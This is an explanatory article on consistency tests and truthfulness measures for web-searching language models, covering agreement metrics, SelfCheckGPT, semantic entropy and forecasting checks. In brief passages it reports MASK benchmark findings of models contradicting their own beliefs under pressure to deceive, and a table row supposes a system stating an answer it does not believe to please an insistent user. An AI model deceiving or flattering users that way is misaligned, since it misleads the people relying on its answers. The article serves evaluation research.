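# Consistency tests and certificates of truthfulness for language models that search the web

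## How a language model that searches the web answers, and what counts as truthful

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. On its own, it can answer only from its training, so it has no information about later events, and it can state a false date as fluently as a true one. A retrieval-augmented system adds a search. Its retriever selects documents, usually web pages, and its generator, which is the language model itself, writes an answer from the question and those documents. Examples include ChatGPT's search feature, Anthropic's Claude with its web search tool, and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results.

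Users of these systems mostly cannot tell whether a given answer is true, and developers face the same difficulty across millions of answers. Consistency tests may help because the tester does not need to know the right answer. The tester asks the system related questions whose true answers constrain one another, such as rewordings, negations and consequences, and checks whether the answers fit together. Researchers have also worked on certificates, which are guarantees about a system's answers that state the conditions under which each guarantee holds.

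In an invented example, someone asks a retrieval-augmented system when a bridge opened. The correct year is 1931. The search returns ten web pages, of which three give 1931 and seven give 1913 because they copied the same typing error. The system answers 1913.

Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google's AI Overview answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. According to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (Miami Herald, 2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, the overview linked to a Facebook page with no opening date, a travel blog with an inexact date, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987.

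### From the question to a cited answer

The system first decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is recent, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly when it depends on established facts. Claude might or might not search for the year a minor bridge opened, and developers can use written instructions to change when it searches. *Search-E1* (2026) recounts that early systems retrieved documents before the model wrote anything, or used prompting to alternate between retrieving and writing, whereas developers now train models to choose when and how to search. In one such training method, Search-R1, the model searches while reasoning and is rewarded for a correct final answer, whether or not the pages it found support that answer.

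If the model searches, it turns the question into one or more queries. In Google's example for Gemini developers, "Who won the euro 2024?" becomes "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The search engine therefore receives the model's wording instead of the user's. Claude typically runs one to three searches to find a single fact, and can run ten or more to compare several things.

The search engine then returns a ranked list. Companies do not disclose how the engine and the model divide the work of choosing sources, so outsiders know little about this step, but there is some indirect evidence. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange forums to ten search-augmented models from five providers and examined 761,495 of the resulting citations. Differences between providers explained 88–96% of the variation in citation quality, and models from the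 same provider drew on a similar mix of sources. The researchers take this as a sign that the search infrastructure does more than the individual model to determine which pages an answer relies on. In the bridge example, the seven-to-three split may well be set before the generator reads any of the pages.

Text from the results now enters the generator's input. In the basic version of Claude's search tool, every result goes in. In newer versions, the model first writes and runs a short program that filters the results, so even a high-ranking page may not reach the generator. Even without a filter, the generator may receive very little of a page, because search engines return short extracts, called snippets, and a model can answer from these without opening the page.

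In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) measured how often this happens. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or a company's chief executive. With ordinary web search switched on, they asked about these facts to GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the episodes in which it searched. In one of these, on 8 August 2026, the researchers asked whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none, and answered that he was, linking to paypal.com, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

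The researchers then gave Luna and six open-weight configurations (models whose parameters anyone can download) an identical, frozen list of search results. Answers written from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. That gap could reflect harder questions as much as shallow reading. A second test gives stronger evidence that reading matters. On 50 claims about sport, gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page in the list, and never when the researchers pasted the same page into its input. The improvement was smaller for qwen3-8b, whose errors fell from 16 in 49 to 8 in 49.

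Readings from inside the models suggest why. When qwen3-8b answered wrongly despite having the page, the player's new club ranked above the old one through part of the network's upper layers, but the old club ranked higher in the last few. The generator can draw on both the documents and its own training, and either can determine the answer. Walters and colleagues caution that their readings describe this competition between the two sources but don't establish its cause.

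Finally, the system writes the answer and attaches citations. Google's format links a span of the answer, marked by its start and end character positions, to a web address. Anthropic's also includes up to 150 characters of the cited text. A citation records that the system has paired certain words with a certain page. In the bridge example, a reader who follows the link will find the year 1913 there.

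### Truthfulness, honesty, support and consistency

The bridge answer is false, but a good deal about it is in order, and separating what is right from what is wrong takes four terms. Two of them come from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, who define them, along with a third that connects them, for any statement S:

- Truthful: ∀S (the system states S ⇒ S is true)
- Honest: ∀S (the system states S ⇒ the system believes S)
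- Undeluded: ∀S (the system believes S ⇒ S is true)

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. A system that is only honest can still state falsehoods, because its beliefs may be false. A system that never states or believes anything trivially meets all three conditions, so the definitions are useful only for a system that also gives informative answers. In practice, Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

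They recommend enforcing truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because a tester can compare a statement with the world without settling what a program believes. Also, a system that believes something false can state it without breaking a rule against saying what it does not believe, and a developer might even arrange for this. Retrieval makes the worry more practical, because what the system takes to be true when it answers depends partly on the pages it has just retrieved.

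"Believes" needs a definition too. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, count an answer y to a question about some quantity Y as honest if y is the value that the system itself rates most probable, given what it observes:

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ,

where P stands for the system's own probabilities. For a retrieval-augmented system the observations include the retrieved pages. Suppose the system in the bridge example starts with no preference between 1913 and 1931, and treats the ten pages as independent witnesses, each with a four-in-five chance of giving the right year. Seven against three is a surplus of four witnesses, each worth odds of 4 to 1, so the system should put odds of 4⁴ = 256 to 1 on 1913. Its answer is then entirely honest, and wrong, because the seven witnesses amount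 to one typing error. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide once a system is capable enough and its observations put it in a position to guess correctly. If nothing on the ten pages betrays the copying, the system is not in that position.

Their definition is exact, but nobody can read a model's probabilities directly. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a practical substitute that is important for consistency tests. They take a model's belief to be the answer it gives under no pressure to deceive, provided that this answer agrees with its answers to related questions. They ask for the fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement, and check whether it contradicts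 its recorded belief.

In their results, accuracy across 27 models rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these correlations may not hold for later ones, but the distinction between honesty and accuracy still applies. In this method, consistent answers are evidence of what a model believes, but checking whether the belief is true requires an answer key.

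An answer has support if it follows from the retrieved documents, whether or not they are right. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) instructs human raters to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy, and to judge only whether the answer represents it accurately. By that standard, the answer 1913 is fully supported. The answer 1931 would be too, with a link to one of the other three pages, so support doesn't help us choose between them.

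Many researchers call this kind of support groundedness or faithfulness. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) distinguishes faithfulness to the input from factuality, which is agreement with the world. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), however, "faithfulness" means that the citation reflects how the system arrived at the answer. If a model wrote 1913 from memory and then found a page to match, its answer would be supported but not faithful in this second sense.

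At the request of the New York Times, the AI startup Oumi tried to measure how far truth and support diverge in a deployed product. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that the company ran questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, through Google's search page and could assess 1,609 of the AI Overviews. About 91% had the right answer, but only 39% had the right answer and backed every claim with the cited sources. The two figures are not quite comparable, because an overview counted as right if it had one correct fact but as supported only if every sentence was, so longer overviews had more chances to fail. Language models did the judging, and people checked a small sample by hand. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble real searches, but neither point explains much of a gap of 52 percentage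 points. Truth and support also diverged the other way, since about half of the individual claims in the overviews with wrong answers were still supported.

Checking for support also doesn't test whether the system chose a sensible page. Seo and colleagues found that 30.6% of citations misrepresented their source and that 27.1% rested on an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. OpenAI's gpt-5 used unsuitable sources in 8.0% of cases and misrepresented its sources in 42.3%, while the figures for Anthropic's claude-haiku were 30.1% and 12.3%. The models rank in opposite orders on the two measures, so an auditor would have to check both to compare them.

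Consistency, the last of the four properties, means that the system's own answers to related questions fit together. Variations on the bridge example show how each property can hold while another fails.

| What the system does | Truthful | Honest | Supported | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1913 to every wording, as its best guess from the ten pages | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Retrieves only pages that give 1913, but answers 1931 from memory every time, as its best guess | yes | yes | no | yes |
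| Has 1913 as its best guess, but writes 1931 to please an insistent user and cites a page with that year | yes | no | yes | no, if a neutral wording brings out 1913 |
| Retrieves different pages for two wordings, and answers 1931 to one and 1913 to the other, each as its best guess | once out of twice | yes | yes | no |

If every answer to a set of related questions is true, the answers cannot contradict one another, so a contradiction proves that at least one of them is false. But a lack of contradictions does not prove that the answers are true. In the top row of the table, the system's answer of 1913 is a stable error, meaning a false answer that it gives however the question is phrased.

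### Tests without an answer key

People want tests that work without an answer key because the truth often takes a lot of work to check, and sometimes nobody knows it. For the 225 facts used by Walters and colleagues, a person had to assign or confirm every adverse label that called for judgement. Evans and colleagues, who want certification bodies to assess whether AI systems are robustly truthful, expect human checking to get harder as the systems improve.

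A consistency test avoids both difficulties. It looks for disagreement among a model's own answers, so it needs no outside evidence. But Alansari and Luqman note that such methods struggle with subtle factual errors. Two swapped digits repeated on seven pages are an error of this kind.

Google's system may generate a fresh response each time, so the same query can produce a right answer and, seconds later, a wrong one, according to the Miami Herald reprint. The correct answer can also change over time. "Alex Chriss" was the correct answer to the PayPal question in 2025 but was false by March 2026, without any change in the system that gave it. We therefore need to know what we can conclude about truth when a system passes a consistency test, and whether that conclusion still holds after release, when the system answers from pages that nobody had seen at the time of the test.

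## Consistency tests and how they are scored

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, put the rule behind every consistency test in a general form. If a relation P between inputs guarantees a relation Q between their true answers, then a model f is consistent when

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

for all inputs. The tester must be able to check both relations. A violation doesn't reveal which of the answers is wrong. Software engineers have long done something similar under the name metamorphic testing: they run a program on related inputs and check that the outputs fit together.

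### Four families of test

In repeated sampling, the tester asks exactly the same question several times, and all the answers must match. Language models usually pick each fragment of text at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The question "When did the bridge open?" can therefore produce 1913 on one run and 1931 on the next.

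A rewording test asks two questions x and x′ with the same meaning and requires the same answer to both, f(x) = f(x′). The tester might ask "When did the bridge open?" and then "In what year did the bridge first open?" Testers often set the temperature to zero so that any difference between the answers comes from the wording and not from chance.

Tests of logical relations use questions with different right answers, where one answer fixes or limits another. In a negation test, a system that answers yes to "Was the bridge open in 1920?" must answer no to "Had the bridge yet to open in 1920?" In an implication test, a system that gives 1913 as the opening year must also say that the bridge was open in 1920 (if it never closed) and that it was 37 years old in 1950. A system that gives 1931 must say that it was not open in 1920 and was 19 years old in 1950. These tests can catch a system that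 gives 1913 under every rewording but denies that the bridge was open in 1920. If 1913 is wrong, though, they can't catch a system that takes it from a web page and reasons from it correctly, because its answers are consistent with each other.

Finally, a system can state probabilities, which must obey the rules of probability to be consistent. If F(A) is the probability that the system gives to a statement A, then F(A) + F(not A) must equal 1, and F(A) ≤ F(B) must hold whenever A implies B. For example, the probability that the bridge opened before 1920 can't be higher than the probability that it opened before 1930.

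### Agreement rate and ambiguity

For repeated sampling and rewording, the tester can simply count how often the answers match. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, use two measures. The agreement rate, which they call self-consistency, belongs to a single question and is the probability that two randomly chosen versions get the same answer. If a question has r versions, and answer a occurs nₐ times among them, then

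agreement rate = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (r(r − 1)).

Ambiguity belongs to a whole set of questions. For n questions,

ambiguity = (1/n) Σₖ maxᵢⱼ 1[answer to version i of question k ≠ answer to version j],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, a question counts in full as soon as any two of its versions get different answers.

Suppose a tester asks three questions about the bridge in four wordings each, which gives six pairs of wordings per question.

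| Question | Four answers | Pairs that agree | Agreement rate | Answer changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did it open? | 1913, 1913, 1913, 1913 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | no |
| How long is it? | 410 m, 410 m, 410 m, 440 m | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | yes |
| Who designed it? | Hale, Hale, Moss, Reed | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | yes |

The average agreement rate is 0.56 and the ambiguity is 2/3, or 67%. The false opening year has the best score.

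Ganesh and colleagues don't specify whether the two random draws can pick the same version. If they can, the formula becomes Σₐ (nₐ/r)², the three rates become 1.00, 0.63 and 0.38, and no question can score below 1/r. This sometimes matters, because they class a question as sensitive to wording when its agreement rate is below 0.8. If nine wordings split eight to one, the rate is 0.78 without repeated draws and 0.80 with them, so the question is classed as sensitive only without repeated draws.

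Ambiguity also depends on the number of versions tested, since an extra version can only add disagreement. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, 23% of questions would be ambiguous after five rewordings and 64% after twenty. Two ambiguity figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same number of versions. The expected agreement rate doesn't depend on the number of versions, provided the two draws are distinct.

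Both measures can differ a lot between models that are equally accurate. Ganesh and colleagues tested models on Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, and changed only the order of the options. Llama2-13B-Chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct were both right about 35% of the time, and each model's accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point across orderings. But ambiguity was 60.5% for Llama2-13B-Chat and 31.0% for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

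Those models date from 2023 and 2024. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave the same answer to the original and all five rewordings of about 70–85% of four-option questions, an ambiguity of 15–30%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions without answer options. The newest were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, both from 2025. At temperature zero, rewording changed the grade of GPT-4.1's answer (correct, incorrect or not attempted) on 29.7% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA, although its average accuracy moved by less than one point. On school mathematics problems, rewording changed the grade 15.1% of the time.

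Larger models were generally steadier, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. For Qwen 3 on the school problems, the share of questions with changing grades fell from 47.6% in the smallest version to 16.5% in the largest. Much stronger models have come out since and may well be steadier too.

The figures from Faghih and colleagues differ slightly from ambiguity as defined above, because their test compares grades instead of answers. If a model answers 1912 to one wording of a question and 1915 to another, and both are wrong, the test counts it as consistent. Grading also requires an answer key. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) uses a similar measure, the probability that a model gets two rewordings both right or both wrong. This probability is high for any accurate model. A model that is right 80% of the time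 must score at least 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, even if its errors are spread evenly over all the questions.

### Chess, forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri and colleagues wanted to test models on decisions that people cannot check. Chess was their example of a task where machines are already superhuman. The engine Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win), and no human can say whether a rating of 0.3 is right. But the rules of chess supply four checks:

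- If a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it.
- With no pawns on the board and no castling, rotating or reflecting the board should change nothing.
- Swapping the two players' positions should change nothing.
- Playing the engine's own recommended move should leave the rating roughly where it was.

They ran the rotation and reflection check on 200,000 random positions and each of the others on 400,000 positions from a database of games. Ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases for rotations and reflections, 19.5% for recommended moves, 6.3% for forced moves and 0.4% for swapped players. Differences above 0.5, a quarter of the scale, were much rarer, at 0.09% for rotations and reflections and at most 0.03% for the rest. In one of the serious cases, a position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of the player's winning chance fell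 from 68% to 0% after the move it recommended was played.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find errors this rare, so the researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the positions that have produced the largest differences so far. For a stronger setting of the engine, it found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. When Leela examined eight times as many continuations per position, failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Stockfish, another superhuman engine with a different design, also failed every kind of check on some positions.

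For forecasts, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 a total of 380 questions in 1,220 variants and took the median of several runs. The last two columns below show how often the violation exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Size of a violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation have probabilities that sum to 1 | distance of the sum from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
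| Rewordings get the same probability | largest gap between two wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities such as sports records move in one direction over the years | (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation of forecasts with years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) = Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) | square root of the gap between the two sides | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Chance explains only a small part of this. When the researchers asked the identical question four times instead of rewording it, they saw less than a fifth as many large violations. The high figures for Bayes' rule may partly reflect the scale. Because the score uses a square root, a gap of 0.04 between the two sides of the rule counts as 0.2, whereas a negation pair has to be off by 0.2 to get the same score.

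They also tested whether making a model more consistent on one rule makes it more consistent on the others. They told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large rewording violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. Each rise is only five more cases, out of 104 for rewording and 51 for Bayes' rule, so it is weak evidence of harm. But nothing suggests that the improvement on negation carried over to the other rules.

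The legal tests had two parts. The first used a small language model trained to predict whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. The researchers reworded one fact in each of 500 cases. When they picked the fact at random, the prediction flipped only if it had been close to 50%. When they looked inside the model and reworded the fact it weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, as did 7% of its "violation" predictions. In the second part, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, and also to versions of each suspect with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail to the suspect but granted it to a version with a worse record.

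Fluri and colleagues point out that finding no failures proves little, since their own random tests missed failures that a directed search then found. Testing a retrieval-augmented system with a few rewordings of each question can miss failures in the same way.

### Turning a contradiction into a betting profit

The four forecasting rules in the table each have their own scale, so a tester can't add up the violations or say which is worst. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, replaced these scales with a single measure, the profit a bettor could make from the forecaster's mistakes without knowing anything about the world.

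Suppose a system gives probability 0.60 to "the bridge opened before 1920" and 0.55 to "the bridge did not open before 1920". We can treat each probability as the price at which the system will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. A bettor sells the system one ticket on each statement and collects 0.60 + 0.55 = 1.15. Exactly one of the statements is true, so the bettor pays out 1 and keeps 0.15, regardless of when the bridge opened. If the two prices had summed to 0.90, the bettor would have bought both tickets and gained 0.10.

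This simple profit is a flawed score because the bettor could repeat the trade without limit, and because it treats all gaps of the same size alike. The pairs (0.50, 0.60) and (0.89, 0.01) both yield 0.10, but the second seems a worse mistake, since the system gives 1% to a statement for which its other answer implies 11%. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume that the system's prices move as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of a statement from p to p′ gains log(p′/p) if the statement is true and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false.

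In the bridge example, the bettor moves the two prices to q and 1 − q, which are consistent. The total gain is

- log(q/0.60) + log(q/0.45) if the bridge opened before 1920, and
- log((1 − q)/0.40) + log((1 − q)/0.55) if it did not.

As q rises, one gain grows and the other shrinks, so the bettor can guarantee the most by making them equal. That happens at q ≈ 0.526, where the profit is about 0.023 either way. It is smaller than 0.15 because the price moves against the bettor. In general the score for a statement and its negation is

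V = −2 log( √(F(A)(1 − F(not A))) + √((1 − F(A))F(not A)) ),

which is zero exactly when the two probabilities sum to 1. The pair (0.50, 0.60) scores about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues use this level as their threshold for a failed check. The pair (0.89, 0.01) scores 0.057. For other rules the bettor solves the same problem with more statements, and since every score is a profit in the same currency, the tester can sum them.

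They applied this to ten rules. Three are negation, rewording and consequence. Four concern "and" and "or", such as F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B). The other three concern conditional probabilities, such as F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B). They also computed an alternative score that measures how many standard deviations the answers are from those of a forecaster that simulates the future many times and counts how often each event happens.

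### Whether consistent forecasters forecast better

Once forecast events have resolved, researchers can compare a model's consistency with its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all of which had resolved by late August 2024. They tested eight language models, most both with and without written reasoning. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

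More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. Over all ten rules, the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.62 on the prediction-site questions and 0.49 on the news questions when inconsistency was measured with the betting score, and 0.85 and 0.66 with the alternative score. The correlation varied widely by rule. With the betting score, it was 0.92 and 0.71 for the conditional rule F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B), but 0.60 and −0.36 for negation. On the news questions, then, forecasters that were more consistent about negations tended to be less accurate.

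A likely reason is that some rules are easy to satisfy without any knowledge. The researchers note that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and rewording checks. It fails the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Rules of this kind require the forecaster to relate several numbers, which is harder to do by default.

The correlations are also weaker evidence than they appear. The comparison covers few models and leaves out any forecaster that did worse than answering 50% every time. Stronger models also tend to be better at many things, and the error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 on the prediction-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

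The same researchers tested more directly whether greater consistency makes forecasts more accurate. They replaced gpt-4o-mini's forecasts with the corrected prices that the bettor would have set, as with 0.526 above. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rule used for the correction, but did not reliably make them more accurate or more consistent on other rules. Consistency may therefore help to rank forecasters that nobody has optimised for it, but developers who train for it could get a better score without better forecasts.

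All of these models are from 2024, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of the prediction-site questions. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions about events up to 2028. Anyone can run these checks on today's models and compare the scores with the outcomes once the questions resolve.

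### How sampling methods produce a warning score

Repeated sampling has a practical use beyond testing, since a developer can run it on each answer and warn the user when the samples disagree. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, designed a method that needs nothing but the model's text output. It works as follows:

1. The model writes its answer at temperature zero.
2. The model answers the same question N more times at temperature 1, so that the samples vary. Manakul and colleagues used N = 20.
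3. For each sentence of the original answer and each sample, a language model judges whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" scores 0, "no" scores 1, and anything else scores 0.5.
4. The warning score of a sentence is its average over the N samples. The score of a whole passage is the average over its sentences.

If the answer includes "The bridge opened in 1913" and 7 of 20 samples do not support this, the sentence scores 7/20 = 0.35. If all 20 support it, it scores 0. Manakul and colleagues also tried comparisons in step 3 that needed less compute, including a small model trained to detect contradictions and a simple word count that measures how rarely each word of the sentence appears in the samples.

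Semantic entropy treats the samples differently. Manakul and colleagues credit the underlying idea to Kuhn and colleagues, who in 2023 proposed attaching probabilities to meanings instead of words. The model first produces a set of answers, say ten. A language model then sorts them into groups, and puts two answers together if each follows from the other, so "It opened in 1913" and "The opening was in 1913" share a group. In the simplest version, the share of answers in group g is p_g, and the score is

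H = −Σ p_g log p_g.

If all ten answers share one meaning, H = 0. If seven answers give 1913 and three give 1931, H = 0.61. If all ten give different years, H reaches its maximum of log 10 = 2.30. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently phrased sentences that all give 1913 would also score 2.30.

SelfCheckGPT scores a particular answer, whereas semantic entropy scores the question. Suppose the system correctly answers 1931 at first, but of 20 further samples, 19 give 1913 and one gives 1931. SelfCheckGPT assigns the answer 1931 a score of 0.95, which would trigger a warning and steer the user away from the right year. The semantic entropy of the 20 samples is only 0.20, because they nearly all agree.

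Manakul and colleagues tested their method, SelfCheckGPT, on 238 short biographies by GPT-3, in which human annotators had marked 73% of the 1,908 sentences as at least partly wrong. They used a standard measure of how well a score ranks wrong sentences above right ones, on which a random ranking would get 73.0 out of 100. SelfCheckGPT got 93.4, and the best score based on GPT-3's own word probabilities got 87.5. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, repeated the method with two newer but small models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). It scored 92 and 90 on the same biographies, but between 54 and 80 on two sets of short factual questions. These sets have different shares of wrong answers, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

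Gupta and colleagues' method borrows from the tests of logical relations. It picks out the names, numbers and dates in an answer and asks the model a question about each. From "Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006", it would ask in which years Argentina won. If the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, the method flags the years. It also flags a fact if the model repeats it but gives several alternatives nearly equal probability. On the short questions, the method did about as well as SelfCheckGPT or better, except where SelfCheckGPT was a few points ahead with Llama.

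All of these scores depend on how the tester draws the samples. Alansari and Luqman stress that consistency methods are very sensitive to the sampling strategy and the variety of prompts, and at a low enough temperature every sample will match and the test will give no warning. According to *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), drawing several samples usually takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer. Their method cuts the time by up to two thirds by reusing computation when several samples begin with the same words. If the system searches the web, the tester must also decide whether to run a new search for each sample, since different pages may lead to different answers.

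### Hard cases

Rewording a question can change its meaning and cause a truthful system to fail a consistency test. If a bridge was finished in 1930 and opened in 1931, "When did the bridge open?" and "When did builders finish the bridge?" have different correct answers. Faghih and colleagues discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, had a language model check that both versions asked for the same information, and had another model check that each version implied the other. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing.

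False alarms are still possible. By the arithmetic used for ambiguity above, if 5% of rewordings shift the meaning, 23% of questions will have at least one shifted version among five. Not every shift changes the answer, so 23% is an upper limit on false alarms, but it is about as large as some of the reported ambiguity figures. Faghih and colleagues tried a stricter screening with several judges, and their conclusions held. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the meaning of their automatic rewordings.

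The original question sometimes has two readings, for instance when an old bridge and its replacement share a name. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) counts an answer as correct if it fits any reading, and also tests a strict rule, under which the answer must fit the intended reading. The lenient rule would allow almost any disagreement in a consistency test. It seems better to specify the intended reading in every version of the question ("the present bridge, not the one it replaced").

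Two answers can also differ only in precision, as "1931" and "11 May 1931" do. They count as different if the tester compares text, and also under the grouping rule of semantic entropy, because the year doesn't imply the day. They count as agreeing if the tester only looks for contradictions, which seems right for most purposes. But a rule based on contradictions can't sort answers into groups, because "the 1930s" is compatible with both 1931 and 1936, which contradict each other. The tester can still compute the share of pairs that agree, which is 2/3 for these three answers, compared with 0 under the grouping rule. In SelfCheckGPT, a sample that says "11 May 1931" supports the sentence "It opened in 1931", but a sample that says "1931" doesn't support "It opened on 11 May 1931", so a more precise answer tends to get a higher warning score.

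Abstentions can change a score even more. Suppose a system answers 1913 to two wordings and says it can't find the date for the other two. If abstaining counts as an answer, the agreement rate is 2/6 = 0.33. If the tester drops abstentions, it is 1. Counting abstentions as answers also rewards systems that abstain often. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, rewording changed the grade on 4.2% of SimpleQA questions for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), compared with 29.7% for GPT-4.1. But on a subset of the same questions, the Llama model declined to answer 95% of the time, and GPT-4.1 11%.

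Faghih and colleagues also had models reword a question several times before answering it. With this step, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 19% of questions instead of 51%. Its correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, and its wrong answers from 40% to 68%. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how often the system answered.

For free-form answers, the tester usually needs a language model to judge whether two answers agree, and this judge makes mistakes. If it misses the difference between 1913 and 1931, for example, the test overstates the system's consistency. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, and in their example it treats "World Cup" and "FIFA World Cup" as the same fact. That is right in a sentence about Argentina's football titles but would be wrong in one about rugby. Manakul and colleagues found that weaker models could not do the judging at all.

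Errors in the other direction especially inflate ambiguity. Suppose a judge wrongly reports disagreement for 3% of pairs that agree. Across many questions, the agreement rate of a perfectly consistent system falls by only 3 points. But four wordings give six pairs per question, so if the errors are independent, about 17% of questions will contain at least one false disagreement and count as ambiguous. Ganesh and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions to avoid this problem, though they acknowledged that people mostly ask for free-form answers. For dates and numbers, a tester can avoid much of the problem by extracting the value from each answer and comparing the values with an ordinary program.

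## Whether consistent answers are evidence of true ones

People run consistency tests mainly because they want to learn something about truth. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, take high consistency to mean that an answer rests on the model's training data, which they treat as a reflection of knowledge about the world. The argument behind such methods has two premises and a conclusion:

1. True answers to related questions fit together, so a contradiction proves that at least one answer is false.
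2. False answers to related questions tend to clash.
3. So answers that fit together are more likely to be true than answers that nobody has tested.

The first premise is a matter of logic, so the strength of the conclusion depends almost entirely on the second. That premise is a claim about how models make errors, and it could hold for one system but not another.

### What a contradiction proves

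The first premise requires the questions to mean the same thing and refer to the same time. Some correct answers change, such as the name of PayPal's chief executive, so testers should include a date in questions that have such answers.

When both conditions hold, the tester can also work out the maximum number of right answers without an answer key. If a question has a single right answer, only one group of matching answers can be right, so the number of right answers can't exceed the size of the largest group. In the earlier example of three questions about the bridge in four wordings each, the largest groups had four answers (the opening year), three (the length) and two (the designer). At most 9 of the 12 answers, or 75%, can therefore be right. The test gives no minimum, because all 12 answers could be wrong. The four answers giving 1913 as the opening year are wrong even though they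 all agree.

### How often false answers clash

The argument for the second premise is that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so the guesses of a model with little information will vary. For example, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that in ten independent trials of one question with a numerical answer, DeepSeek-V3 wrongly gave 2 or 3, and the wrong answers of Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went as high as 6 and 7.

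However, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) also points out that training text inevitably contains errors and half-truths. If many texts repeat the same error, a model can learn it as it would a fact, and will then produce it just as reliably. A retrieval-augmented system can also reliably repeat an error it has fetched. The bridge system's false answers (opened in 1913, open in 1920, 37 years old in 1950) are consistent with one another, so they pass the consistency test.

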